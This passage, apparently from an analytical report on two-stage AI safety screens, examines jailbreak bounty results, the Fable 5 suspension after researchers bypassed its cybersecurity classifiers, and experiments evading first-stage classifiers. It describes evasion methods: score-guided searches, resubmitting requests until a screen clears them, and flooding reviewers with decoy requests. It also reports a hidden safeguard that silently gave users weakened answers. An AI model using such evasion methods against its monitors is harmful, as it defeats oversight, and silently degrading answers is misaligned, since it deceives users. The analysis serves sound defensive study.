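| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 33 (mean of all five) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 30 (the only one) | 0.050% |

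The rate fell by 73% from the oldest system to the newest, but the newest system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. If one more tester had succeeded, its rate would have been 0.0101, which is worse than the cascade's.

The newest system's result is no evidence that it is stronger than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems are better than the oldest one. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand, which is less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four were equally strong, a gap at least that large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Both calculations are rough and assume that successes are independent of each other.

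All three newer systems achieved that improvement while refusing less production traffic than the oldest one in the table. They also refuse far less than the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in 2025. Those classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic and increased computation by 23%.

The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort because an attempt could be a carefully planned request or a trivial variation on the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 1,736 hours on the newest system, or about 114 attempts an hour. The hours to discovery in the table come from the successful testers' own reports and leave out everyone who failed. For the newest system, the tester who found the one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours, compared with the estimated 1,736 hours spent by the whole group.

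### What the cheap first stage changed

The most useful comparison for tiered screening is between the single strong classifier and the cascade. Their rates are almost identical, which, taken at face value, means that the lightweight first stage saved a great deal of computation without reducing detection.

However, Anthropic built the single classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and the cascade's second stage from the newer Haiku 4.5. If the newer classifier was better, *r* may have risen while the first stage lowered *q*, and the two changes may have cancelled out. Testing the newer classifier alone would have helped settle this, but none of the four rounds did so. Cunningham and colleagues also do not report which stage the five successful approaches got past.

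They do explain how they chose the first stage's threshold. They set it so that the first stage would escalate the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming. This ensures a high *q* on attacks that Anthropic already knows about, but gives much less assurance about attacks that people design after the threshold is in place, which are the ones that matter once people adapt.

Discovery times look worse for the cascade. Its five vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average, which Cunningham and colleagues say is less than for the single classifier, though their text doesn't give that system's average. One of the single classifier's two vulnerabilities took 100 hours. The other must have taken less than 30, because the longest time to a first discovery in any of the four systems was 30 hours, for the newest one. The single classifier's average was therefore between 50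 and 65 hours, and nearly all of the difference from the cascade's average comes from one person's 100-hour search.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions before testing the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones to practise on, removed the limit on free access and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably would have made testers faster against any screen. The shorter discovery time is a reason for some caution about the cascade, but it is weak evidence that the lightweight first stage made the cascade easier to break.

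Tests on recorded attacks hold conditions constant, but they don't show how attackers would adapt to the screen. Anthropic ran its linear probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, but the attackers were not trying to get past the probe and never saw how it responded. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that developers who rely on fixed test sets can overfit their screens to them, and they recommend regular testing by people. Their testing also found software bugs that worked as jailbreaks, a kind of failure that can occur however good a screen's criteria are.

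### Experts outside the programme

Nobody in the bounty programme found an approach that got the cascade to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They do not name the experts. They thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system.

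The bounty's low pay may help explain the difference. One success in 1,736 hours, at the maximum payment of $35,000, comes to about $20 per hour. Skilled security researchers can usually earn more elsewhere. A government team has salaries and its own software, and a well-funded attacker might too.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, an outside tester, describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one.

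Part of that difference reflects what the team already knew. It used a public attack on the earlier model, so the ten minutes are roughly the time needed to reuse a known technique. It had to develop a new attack for the later model, and the seven hours include that work. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. Discovery times therefore measure how long a screen holds against the first person to break it, and are a poor guide to how long it holds against later attackers.

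The protection also varies by type of request and by company. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The long times were for the same few dangers that the screens cover. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards for a few dangers, including separate classifiers and extra training, and sees little sign that models become robust just by becoming more capable.

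His team had nonetheless broken every model it had tried, and he calls time a rough metric. He also expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, which makes the times hard to compare from year to year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature from May, reports that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours in the talk, but if the team had better tools by then, it may have faced a stronger screen.

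In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation lets one person run many more trials in an hour, so an hour of effort now represents more testing. None of the posts on the institute's list up to 26 October 2026 announces a newer figure for the time needed to defeat a deployed screen.

### OpenAI's figures for the model without its screen

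OpenAI has published more about how well its models refuse requests than about how well its screen withstands attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, these tests attack the model directly, without the classifiers that protect it in production. In the airport model, they measure the basic check, *b*, but not *q* or *r*.

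A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the model would refuse all of the first ten only 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however often someone tries, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. OpenAI therefore also runs a harder test in which an automated attacker changes its strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, even though the attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training.

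OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra went through rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing, and that OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from previous rounds. The overview does not say how many hours testers spent or how many jailbreaks they found. The claim that Astra is much more robust than its predecessor has some support for the model itself. OpenAI gives no figure for the complete system, including its two-stage screen, that is comparable with Anthropic's 0.005 per thousand attempts.

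### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The bounty programme set out to find broad jailbreaks. In June 2026 a narrow one was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic does not say in its posts about the episode whether these classifiers work in two stages. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch with the US government, the AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

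On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

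The classifiers had let these requests through. Anthropic regards this as a minor failure. It says that the classifiers block such requests only as a safety margin, and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. This is a reasonable argument about how much harm the failure could do, but it is harder to reconcile with the policy Anthropic published after the models returned, which lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. If the classifiers were supposed to stop exploit code, they let through at least one request that went beyond the safety margin.

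Most public information about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the report. The company says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* confirms the suspension and return and describes the new limits as a response to the government's concerns.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The fix took less than three weeks, much faster than the periodic reviews that Chakrabarti and Strauss expected for the airline profile. But Anthropic gives no figure for related techniques, and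 it acknowledges that the new classifier wrongly flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its industry partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably be rated 0, although it led to a suspension of more than two weeks.

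*Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September with Fable 5's successor, says that users may now have the new model look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic therefore now openly allows much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June.

### Testers who see only outcomes

Participants in the bounty programme could send requests and see the responses, much as an ordinary misuser with time and skill could. Government testers have sometimes known more about the system, as the AI Security Institute did when it tested ChatGPT agent.

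The bounty result does not rule out success by a determined attacker, even one who sees only outcomes. In 1,736 hours, testers found no approach that answered all eight questions. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one such discovery per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person of similar skill. The calculation treats every tester's hours as interchangeable, so a better attacker might need much less time.

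Someone who had the screen's thresholds and weights could test a request without sending it. The provider would see no failed attempts, and no account would be at risk until the request was ready. The published discovery times include the time testers spent learning from refusals, which this person could skip, so those times are not an estimate of how long the screen would hold against someone with this access.

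## What happens when an attacker can query the first stage freely?

Companies now sell AI models that an operator can use as a ready-made first stage. Anyone can query the same model, so an attacker can test requests on it without the operator seeing the failed attempts. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how much this helps an attacker. In their November 2026 experiment, AI models screened requests to websites for attempts to break in. None of the requests was a prompt to an AI system.

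The same structure applies to prompts, because nobody examines the prompts that the first stage clears. An attacker who can see a prompt screen's scores could also search for low-scoring versions of a request. The percentages carry over much less well. A web attack has to contain something that works on the target's software, but a harmful question to a chatbot can be phrased in many ways, which probably gives attackers more room to adapt. The researchers also ran no second stage, so their results concern only *q*, not *r*.

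### Public models and private thresholds

A decision model reads a text once and answers fixed questions about it, giving a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing a reply. The US company TypeSafe AI announced its decision model Jev on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare followed on 1 October with Clef and the smaller Clef-flash, whose weights anyone can download. Cloudflare's *Changelog* suggests using them to block requests, escalate cases to a person, apply a written policy to user submissions and check an AI agent's actions. IO+'s *Dutch AI model Metis takes on US giants in automated decisions* (2026) describes a form of tiered screening in which a competitor's customers can act automatically on confident answers and send borderline cases to a person.

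A first stage that an operator trains on its own traffic stays private, and so does Anthropic's probe. An operator that uses a public model still keeps its threshold and the wording of its question private. Wording makes some difference. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) varied the instructions and the sample of test cases, and the accuracy of two decision models moved by 5 to 15 percentage points per task. The attacker in the web experiment had both the wording and the threshold, because the search used the operator's question and stopped once the score fell below the operator's threshold. A real attacker would usually know a little less.

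### Attacks the first stage has never seen

Before testing any search, Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how first stages handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. They took harmless traffic from a public recording of people using 692 real websites and inserted known attacks from seven families into copies of these requests, one attack per request. In the original collection of attacks, every attack arrived in the same standard request, so a simple classifier could identify the attacks perfectly without reading them. Once the attacks were placed in real requests, that classifier did no better than chance.

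To simulate a new family, the researchers removed one family at a time from everything an operator would fit: the training data, the adjustment that turns scores into probabilities, and the thresholds. They set each threshold so that the first stage would escalate 5% of harmless requests. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, this budget nearly equals the escalated share *e*. It is also close to the 5.5% in Anthropic's system.

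Two of the first stages, ModernBERT (a small language model) and a simpler classifier based on short strings of characters, were trained on the six remaining families. Jev, Clef, Clef-flash and Qwen2.5-7B (a general language model) received no such training and only answered whether a request was an attempt to attack or abuse the web application. The researchers also tested the Core Rule Set, a free collection of hand-written rules from the security organisation OWASP, and a detector trained only on normal traffic.

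| First stage | Held-out path traversal, 5% budget | Worst of seven families, 5% budget | Worst of seven families, 0.1% budget | Recent exploits, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| Clef | 98% | 98% | 68% | 97% |
| Clef-flash | 76% | 68% | 8% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 82% | not tested | 82% |
| ModernBERT | 56% | 56% | 6% | 68% |
| Character strings | 3% | 3% | 0% | 41% |
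| Core Rule Set | 86% | 81% | 46% | 66% |
| Normal traffic only | 46% | 46% | 30% | 11% |

The trained detectors did worst on path traversal, a family of attacks that try to retrieve files a website isn't supposed to share. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on the family and about 55% of the same requests when it had not. Over ten training runs, the share it escalated ranged from 50% to 81%. It also gave between 37% and 60% of the attacks a probability below 5%, so an analyst who trusted the score would have dismissed them.

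The ten runs used the same data and settings and differed only through chance in training. All of them escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the known families, so a test on familiar attacks would not have revealed the weakness or shown which run had it worst. The weakness was also limited to certain families, and ModernBERT came within two points of Jev on four of the seven.

The classifier based on character strings escalated 3% of path traversal attacks and 4.6% of harmless requests. For these attacks it did worse than random selection, which would escalate both at the same rate (*q* = *e*), even though nobody had adapted to it.

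Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. However, the operator never trained these models, so holding out a family changes neither their scores nor the budget's threshold, which depends only on harmless traffic. The models did well on attacks missing from the operator's data, but they may have seen the same public attacks during their original training.

The researchers therefore added 423 exploits for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 and 2026, and Jev escalated 98% of them. Some of that success came from the general look of the requests, which a scanning tool had generated. The researchers took 62 of the requests and replaced only the attack with a harmless value. Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless versions, while Qwen2.5-7B and the rule set escalated about 2%. Jev was the worst of the three at separating exploits from their harmless versions, with a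 gap of 63 percentage points between the two escalation rates, compared with 82 for Qwen2.5-7B and 73 for the rule set.

### A search guided by the score

The researchers then ran a program that tried to get up to 100 of the held-out attacks past each of four models. The program altered an attack, read the probability the model returned, and continued from the versions with the lowest probabilities. At Jev's published price, the 300 queries allowed per attack cost less than one cent.

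Jev had escalated 99 of the 100 original attacks. The search got 19% of those 99 past Jev within 100 queries and 43% within 300. Attacks that Jev first scored as more suspicious were harder to get through. The search succeeded with 56% of the attacks first scored below 0.93, but only 19% of those at 0.96 or above.

Many of these successes did not last, because Jev can give different answers to the same request. The 43 requests that got through had scored just below the threshold, and the search had stopped the first time Jev let each one through. When the researchers submitted each request five more times, Jev escalated 60% of these submissions, so an attacker who sent each request once more could expect to get about 17 through. Only 18 requests got through in most of the repeats, and four in all of them.

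Jev's answers are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated 1,813 requests, at most 1.6% of its escalation decisions changed, and Li found that five of 1,080 decisions had changed a day later. The variation mattered here because the search led to requests at the threshold, where a tiny change in the score reverses the decision. It also comes from how the model runs and isn't deliberate, unlike the randomness in random review. An attacker could send the same request until Jev cleared it, but every escalated copy would give the second stage a chance to detect the attack. The researchers did not study this tactic.

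The search got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef within 150 queries, compared with 28% of the same attacks for Jev. A test that counted only first successes would have rated the two models about equally, but Clef gave identical answers on repeated calls, so all of its failures persisted. Clef-flash and Qwen2.5-7B did far worse. Every attack they had originally escalated got through, after a median of seven queries.

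The researchers also tried five alterations chosen in advance, without any feedback. Jev still escalated at least 98.8% of attacks under each of them, and Clef at least 94%, so getting past these two took a search that used feedback. One alteration cut Qwen2.5-7B's escalation from 88% to 23%, and another cut ModernBERT's from 93% to 43%. An operator could keep a first stage like ModernBERT private, but doing so offers little protection against an alteration that works without trial requests.

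### Moving to another model or a smaller budget

Requests that evaded one model rarely evaded another. None of those that evaded Qwen2.5-7B evaded Jev or Clef, and only 5% of those that evaded Jev evaded Clef. An attacker who practises on a public model therefore gains much less if the operator uses a different one. These results probably understate how well attacks could transfer, because the search stopped as soon as a request evaded its target model and did not look for requests that evade two models at once.

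An attacker's search is easier when the second stage can examine less traffic. If it can examine only 1% of harmless traffic, the first stage can escalate only requests with higher scores, so the attacker does not need to lower the score as far.

| Share of harmless traffic escalated | Attacks the search got past Jev | Attacks the search got past Clef |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% of 99 | 26% of 72 |
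| 1% | 71% of 98 | 75% of 68 |
| 0.1% | all of 89 | 97% of 60 |

The percentages leave out attacks the model would have cleared anyway, and there are more of those at smaller budgets. Counting all 100 attacks, Jev's *q* after the search is 56% at a 5% budget, about 28% at 1% and zero at 0.1%. These figures count a single favourable answer as a success, so Jev looks worse than it would with repeated calls. Even so, a budget that looks adequate for unaltered attacks can give almost no protection against an attacker who searches. Before the search, Jev escalated at least 82% of every family at the 0.1% budget.

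### Filling the second stage with harmless requests

An attacker can also try to exhaust the second stage by sending harmless requests that the first stage escalates. *BenchOverflow* (2026) notes that OWASP lists uncontrolled resource use among the risks of language-model applications, and cites work in which false alarms from a safeguard denied service to ordinary users.

If the second stage can examine *S* requests a second and the first stage escalates a share *p* of what the attacker sends, the attacker must send *S* / *p* requests a second to fill the second stage. Kisielewicz and colleagues consider a second stage that handles ten requests a second. The first stage escalates 5% of ordinary requests, so an attacker sending only those would need 10 / 0.05 = 200 a second.

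| Harmless requests sent | Needed per second against Jev | Against Clef | Against the character-string classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 200 | about 200 | about 200 |
| Naturally similar to attacks | 99 | 122 | 30 |
| Altered to look unusual | 23 | about 10 | 200 or more |

Clef escalated 97% of the altered requests, so almost every one used an examination. The requests in the middle row came from normal browsing, where page elements sometimes produce text that resembles an attack. An operator cannot simply refuse either kind on arrival, because real customers send the ones from normal browsing, and a simple rule against the altered ones would also refuse 7% of the distinct requests in the recording.

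The calculation assumes that the second stage has no ordinary traffic to examine. A website with ten million requests a day receives about 116 a second on average and escalates about 5.8 of them at a 5% budget. The second stage can then examine only 4.2 more a second, and an attacker could use up that capacity against Clef with about four altered requests a second.

The damage from flooding the second stage depends on how the operator handles escalated requests that there is no time to review. If half of them go unreviewed and the operator clears those, overall detection halves. If the operator blocks them instead, it also refuses ordinary users. It could raise the escalation threshold to reduce the load, but the score-guided search succeeds more often when fewer requests are escalated. An AI provider whose second stage is a model can pay for more computing power, but one that uses human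 reviewers can't expand the team within an hour.

Keeping the first stage private helps more clearly here than it did against the fixed alterations. An attacker can try natural-looking requests on a public model and keep only those it escalates. Clef escalated 49% of the 51 requests that Jev escalated, compared with 8% of all the harmless requests that resembled attacks. ModernBERT, which outsiders could not query, escalated 14% to 33% of the 51, depending on which family the researchers had held out. It escalated 15% to 23% of all the harmless requests that resembled attacks, so practising on Jev gave little consistent advantage against it.

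### A cheaper check in front of the first stage

For a website with ten million requests a day, Jev would cost about $93,000 a year and Clef about $614,000. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested whether a cheaper check could screen every request and forward only the most suspicious 20% to Jev, with the two together still escalating 5% of harmless traffic to the second stage.

With the Core Rule Set in front of Jev, the combination escalated at least 89% of every held-out family but only 73% of the recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on exploits that bypass a login, escalating 29% of them, compared with 86% for Jev alone. These requests can look like ordinary use of the website, and the rules gave 80% of them a score of zero, so most of the ones Jev would have caught never reached it.

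Jev alone escalated 99% of held-out path traversal attacks. Putting a trained detector in front of it lowered that to 79% with one of the ModernBERT runs and 19% with the character-string classifier, because the combination missed attacks that the detector missed.

The savings may not be worth much either. If the second stage examines 5% of requests, it costs more in total than Jev once a single examination costs more than 20 Jev calls, or about $0.0005. Anthropic's cascade spent most of its computation on the first stage, but an operator whose second stage is a person or an expensive model has little to gain from a cheaper first stage.

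### Limitations of the web experiment

The providers of Jev and Clef do not fully disclose their training data, and all seven attack families were public, so the models may have trained on them. Exploits that appeared after a model's release are a better test, but there were only nine for Jev, which escalated all of them, and five for Clef, which escalated four. Jev's result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true escalation rate as low as 66%, and all nine exploits belonged to known classes of attack. The researchers also wanted to replay Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021, with a language model trained before that date, but they dropped the plan when the model failed a preliminary test on older attacks.

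Only three of the families had at least 1,000 held-out attacks, and their results differed widely, so results on a new family could be better or worse than on any of them. The trained detectors were small, and the researchers did not test whether a large model trained on the known families would also confidently classify unfamiliar attacks as safe.

The search used one set of alterations and at most 300 queries per attack. A more persistent attacker might do better, and an operator might make the search harder by limiting queries or hiding the scores. The search also counted an attack as successful once the first stage cleared it, without checking that the altered request still worked against a real website.

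An operator that rents its first-stage model does not control when that model changes. By 27 October, TypeSafe's default version of Jev had moved to a new release. On 500 fixed test requests, the new release shifted the probabilities by 0.067 on average and moved 19 of them across 0.5. Cloudflare does not give version numbers for the Clef it hosts, so an operator might not know that it had changed. Such changes could also make an attack prepared on the older version fail, but the researchers did not test this.

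### Jev as a first stage for prompts

Jev did less well when Li tested it on prompts from public safety test sets. It let through 25.5% of the harmful prompts, and Laya, a small open decision model, let through 81.5%. Li considers the accuracy figures too low because some of the test sets' labels are doubtful. The test did not impose a 5% budget, and no attacker was adapting to the models.

In a second test, Jev screened requests and escalated some to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At the threshold Li chose, the two stages together missed 11.6% of harmful requests, the same as the larger model on its own, but Jev had to escalate 65.6% of the traffic. Many of the test requests came from collections of harmful prompts, so ordinary traffic would probably need fewer escalations.

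Using two stages cost only 4.3% less than sending every request to the larger model. The requests that Jev sent on cost about 76% of that baseline, and Jev's own calls added about another 20%. With a lower threshold, using two stages cost 4.7% more than the baseline. The main benefit was speed, since Jev cleared roughly a third of requests in about 0.3 seconds.

Even these thresholds may not hold on new prompts. When Li chose a threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the first stage caused at least one extra miss in 47% of trials. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested decision models on six datasets and concluded that operators need to validate them on each task. Operators also cannot reuse a threshold after switching models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the average gap between stated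 confidence and accuracy ranged from 2.6% to 26.6% across the systems it compared, while their accuracy varied much less.

In the web experiment, Jev's scores differed greatly even between two sets of harmless requests. It assigned a probability of attack above 0.5 to 0.6% of the real browsing requests, but to 91.8% of the artificial harmless requests in a dataset from 2007. With a 5% budget on the 2007 dataset, Jev escalated only 10% of one held-out attack family, while ModernBERT escalated all of it. Kisielewicz and colleagues attribute ModernBERT's success mainly to a quirk of the dataset, in which most attack families share a feature that harmless requests lack.

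## Does keeping the criteria secret help?

AI providers keep their scores and thresholds private to make it harder for people to work out how to avoid being flagged. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly hid the outcome of one safeguard as well, so users could not tell when it had affected their answers.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic announced safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the company promised to tell users when this happened. Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card. It covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

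*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's activations or make small changes to its weights. Anthropic would not notify the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

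Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still gives the reasons for restricting this work. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. Many AI researchers were angry, mainly because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

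Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, links to Maxwell Zeff's report in WIRED and quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because outsiders can probe it, and that this takes time. A hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. Flagged requests of this kind would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

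If people can see which requests the screen flags, they can look for versions that score just below the threshold. To catch those, the operator has to lower the threshold, which also flags more harmless requests, as in the earlier example with five harmful requests. Hiding the outcomes gives people less to learn from, so the operator may be able to leave the threshold where it was.

It is unclear how large this effect was for Fable 5. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers, and according to the revised system card, the company had put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision later. The visible safeguards were broad. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports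 that the question "What is protein?" triggered one. But the 0.03% figure is a share of traffic rather than sessions, and it comes from safeguards that covered different subjects, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of the effect of visibility.

While the safeguard was hidden, only Anthropic could check the company's claim that it produced very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that complaints about wrongly blocked requests had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers, and people cannot complain about a flag they never see. One commenter says they were switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. They say Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

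Hiding the screening outcome slows attackers less if they can judge the answers for themselves. The essay argues that automated searches need a clear signal after each attempt, and that it is hard to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one. Two commenters disagree about how easily attackers could tell, and neither offers a test. One expects that a well-resourced state would recognise the weakened answers within hours. The other doubts that somebody who has never seen the model at full strength could recognise them.

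The essay's author wonders why, if hidden safeguards are harder to break, Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity too. Someone building a training system can measure whether it runs faster, but someone who asks for software vulnerabilities and gets none cannot tell whether there were any. One drawback of hiding the safeguards is that a defender flagged by mistake might take an empty result as a sign that their software was safe.

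### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
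| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |
| Out of scope | Fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping | Leave to other classifiers or allow |

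Readers can predict the clearest cases from this list alone. For example, exploit development is supposed to trigger the classifiers, and according to the system card, they flagged 407 of 410 runs on an exploit development benchmark. The list is much less informative about low-risk dual use, where Anthropic expects to allow many requests and block many others.

Some of the distinctions also depend on facts outside the request. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Whether a search for vulnerabilities counts as high-risk depends on what other models can find, so the classification changes as those models improve. A person could learn all the criteria and still not know how to change a harmful request so that it passes.

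According to the system card, the screen uses a probe and then a trained classifier, much like the one for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic even mentions in the card that it weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI reveals less about how its screens work, and in practice this is the main difference between the two companies. Its 2025 post on biology describes refusals, monitoring, account enforcement and red-teaming in general terms, and says the company is withholding sensitive details that could help people get round its safeguards.

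### When hiding the rule makes a screen less accurate

Keeping a rule secret can increase the operator's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) extends the model of Hardt and colleagues to people who cannot see the rule and have to guess it from other people's results. In its running example, a bank does not say how it decides on loans, so applicants look at who got one and adjust their applications. In Germany, a campaign similarly collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's secret formula.

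If *f* is the bank's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of it, the price of opacity is the difference between two error rates:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

One of their experiments uses artificial applicants whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those with a score of 0 or more deserve a loan. Approval is worth 2 to applicants, and each point they add to their score takes 1 away from that, so they are willing to add up to two points. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 2. If the threshold is public, everyone who starts above 0 gets to 2, nobody else finds it worthwhile, and the bank makes no mistakes.

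Suppose the bank hides its threshold of 2 and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 see no need to raise theirs. The bank rejects both groups, 47.7% of the population, although they all deserve a loan. Yet only 0.6% of the original scores fall between the estimate and the real threshold. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the threshold is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the bank wrongly rejects 4% of the population.

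In the experiment, applicants estimated the threshold from samples of earlier decisions. Keeping the threshold secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had very few samples, and by about 30 points when they had roughly 100 or more.

Ghalme and colleagues also prove a condition under which secrecy must make the bank less accurate. In slightly simplified notation, the price of opacity is positive if

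share of applicants whose result changes > 2 × err(*f*, *f*)

Secrecy can only turn approvals into rejections. Applicants who know the rule will meet it whenever doing so is worthwhile, so having to guess cannot win approval for anyone who would not have been approved under a public rule. Each changed result either corrects one of the bank's mistakes or creates a new one. Secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the bank would have made under a public rule, so if it changes more than twice that many results, it creates more mistakes than it corrects.

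The researchers also simulated how applicants would adapt, using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy reduced the bank's accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about four when they had seen 4,096. In other cases, secrecy can make the bank more accurate.

These models describe applicants who want approval, many of whom deserve it. Secrecy makes the bank less accurate because so many of the people it leads the bank to reject are creditworthy. If those people were all fraudsters, secrecy would make the bank more accurate. Likewise, when the applicants are attackers, secrecy cannot help a harmful request pass in this model as long as the rule stays the same, and it may stop some.

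Keeping an AI screen's criteria secret harms people with harmless requests near the boundary, who might have phrased them differently if they had known what triggers a flag. These people all end up refused, and Anthropic's refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5 is 0.05%, so secrecy can have changed the result for at most 0.05% of traffic. A provider may accept that to stop a few very dangerous requests, whereas in the model of applicants, a wrongful rejection is as bad as a wrongful acceptance.

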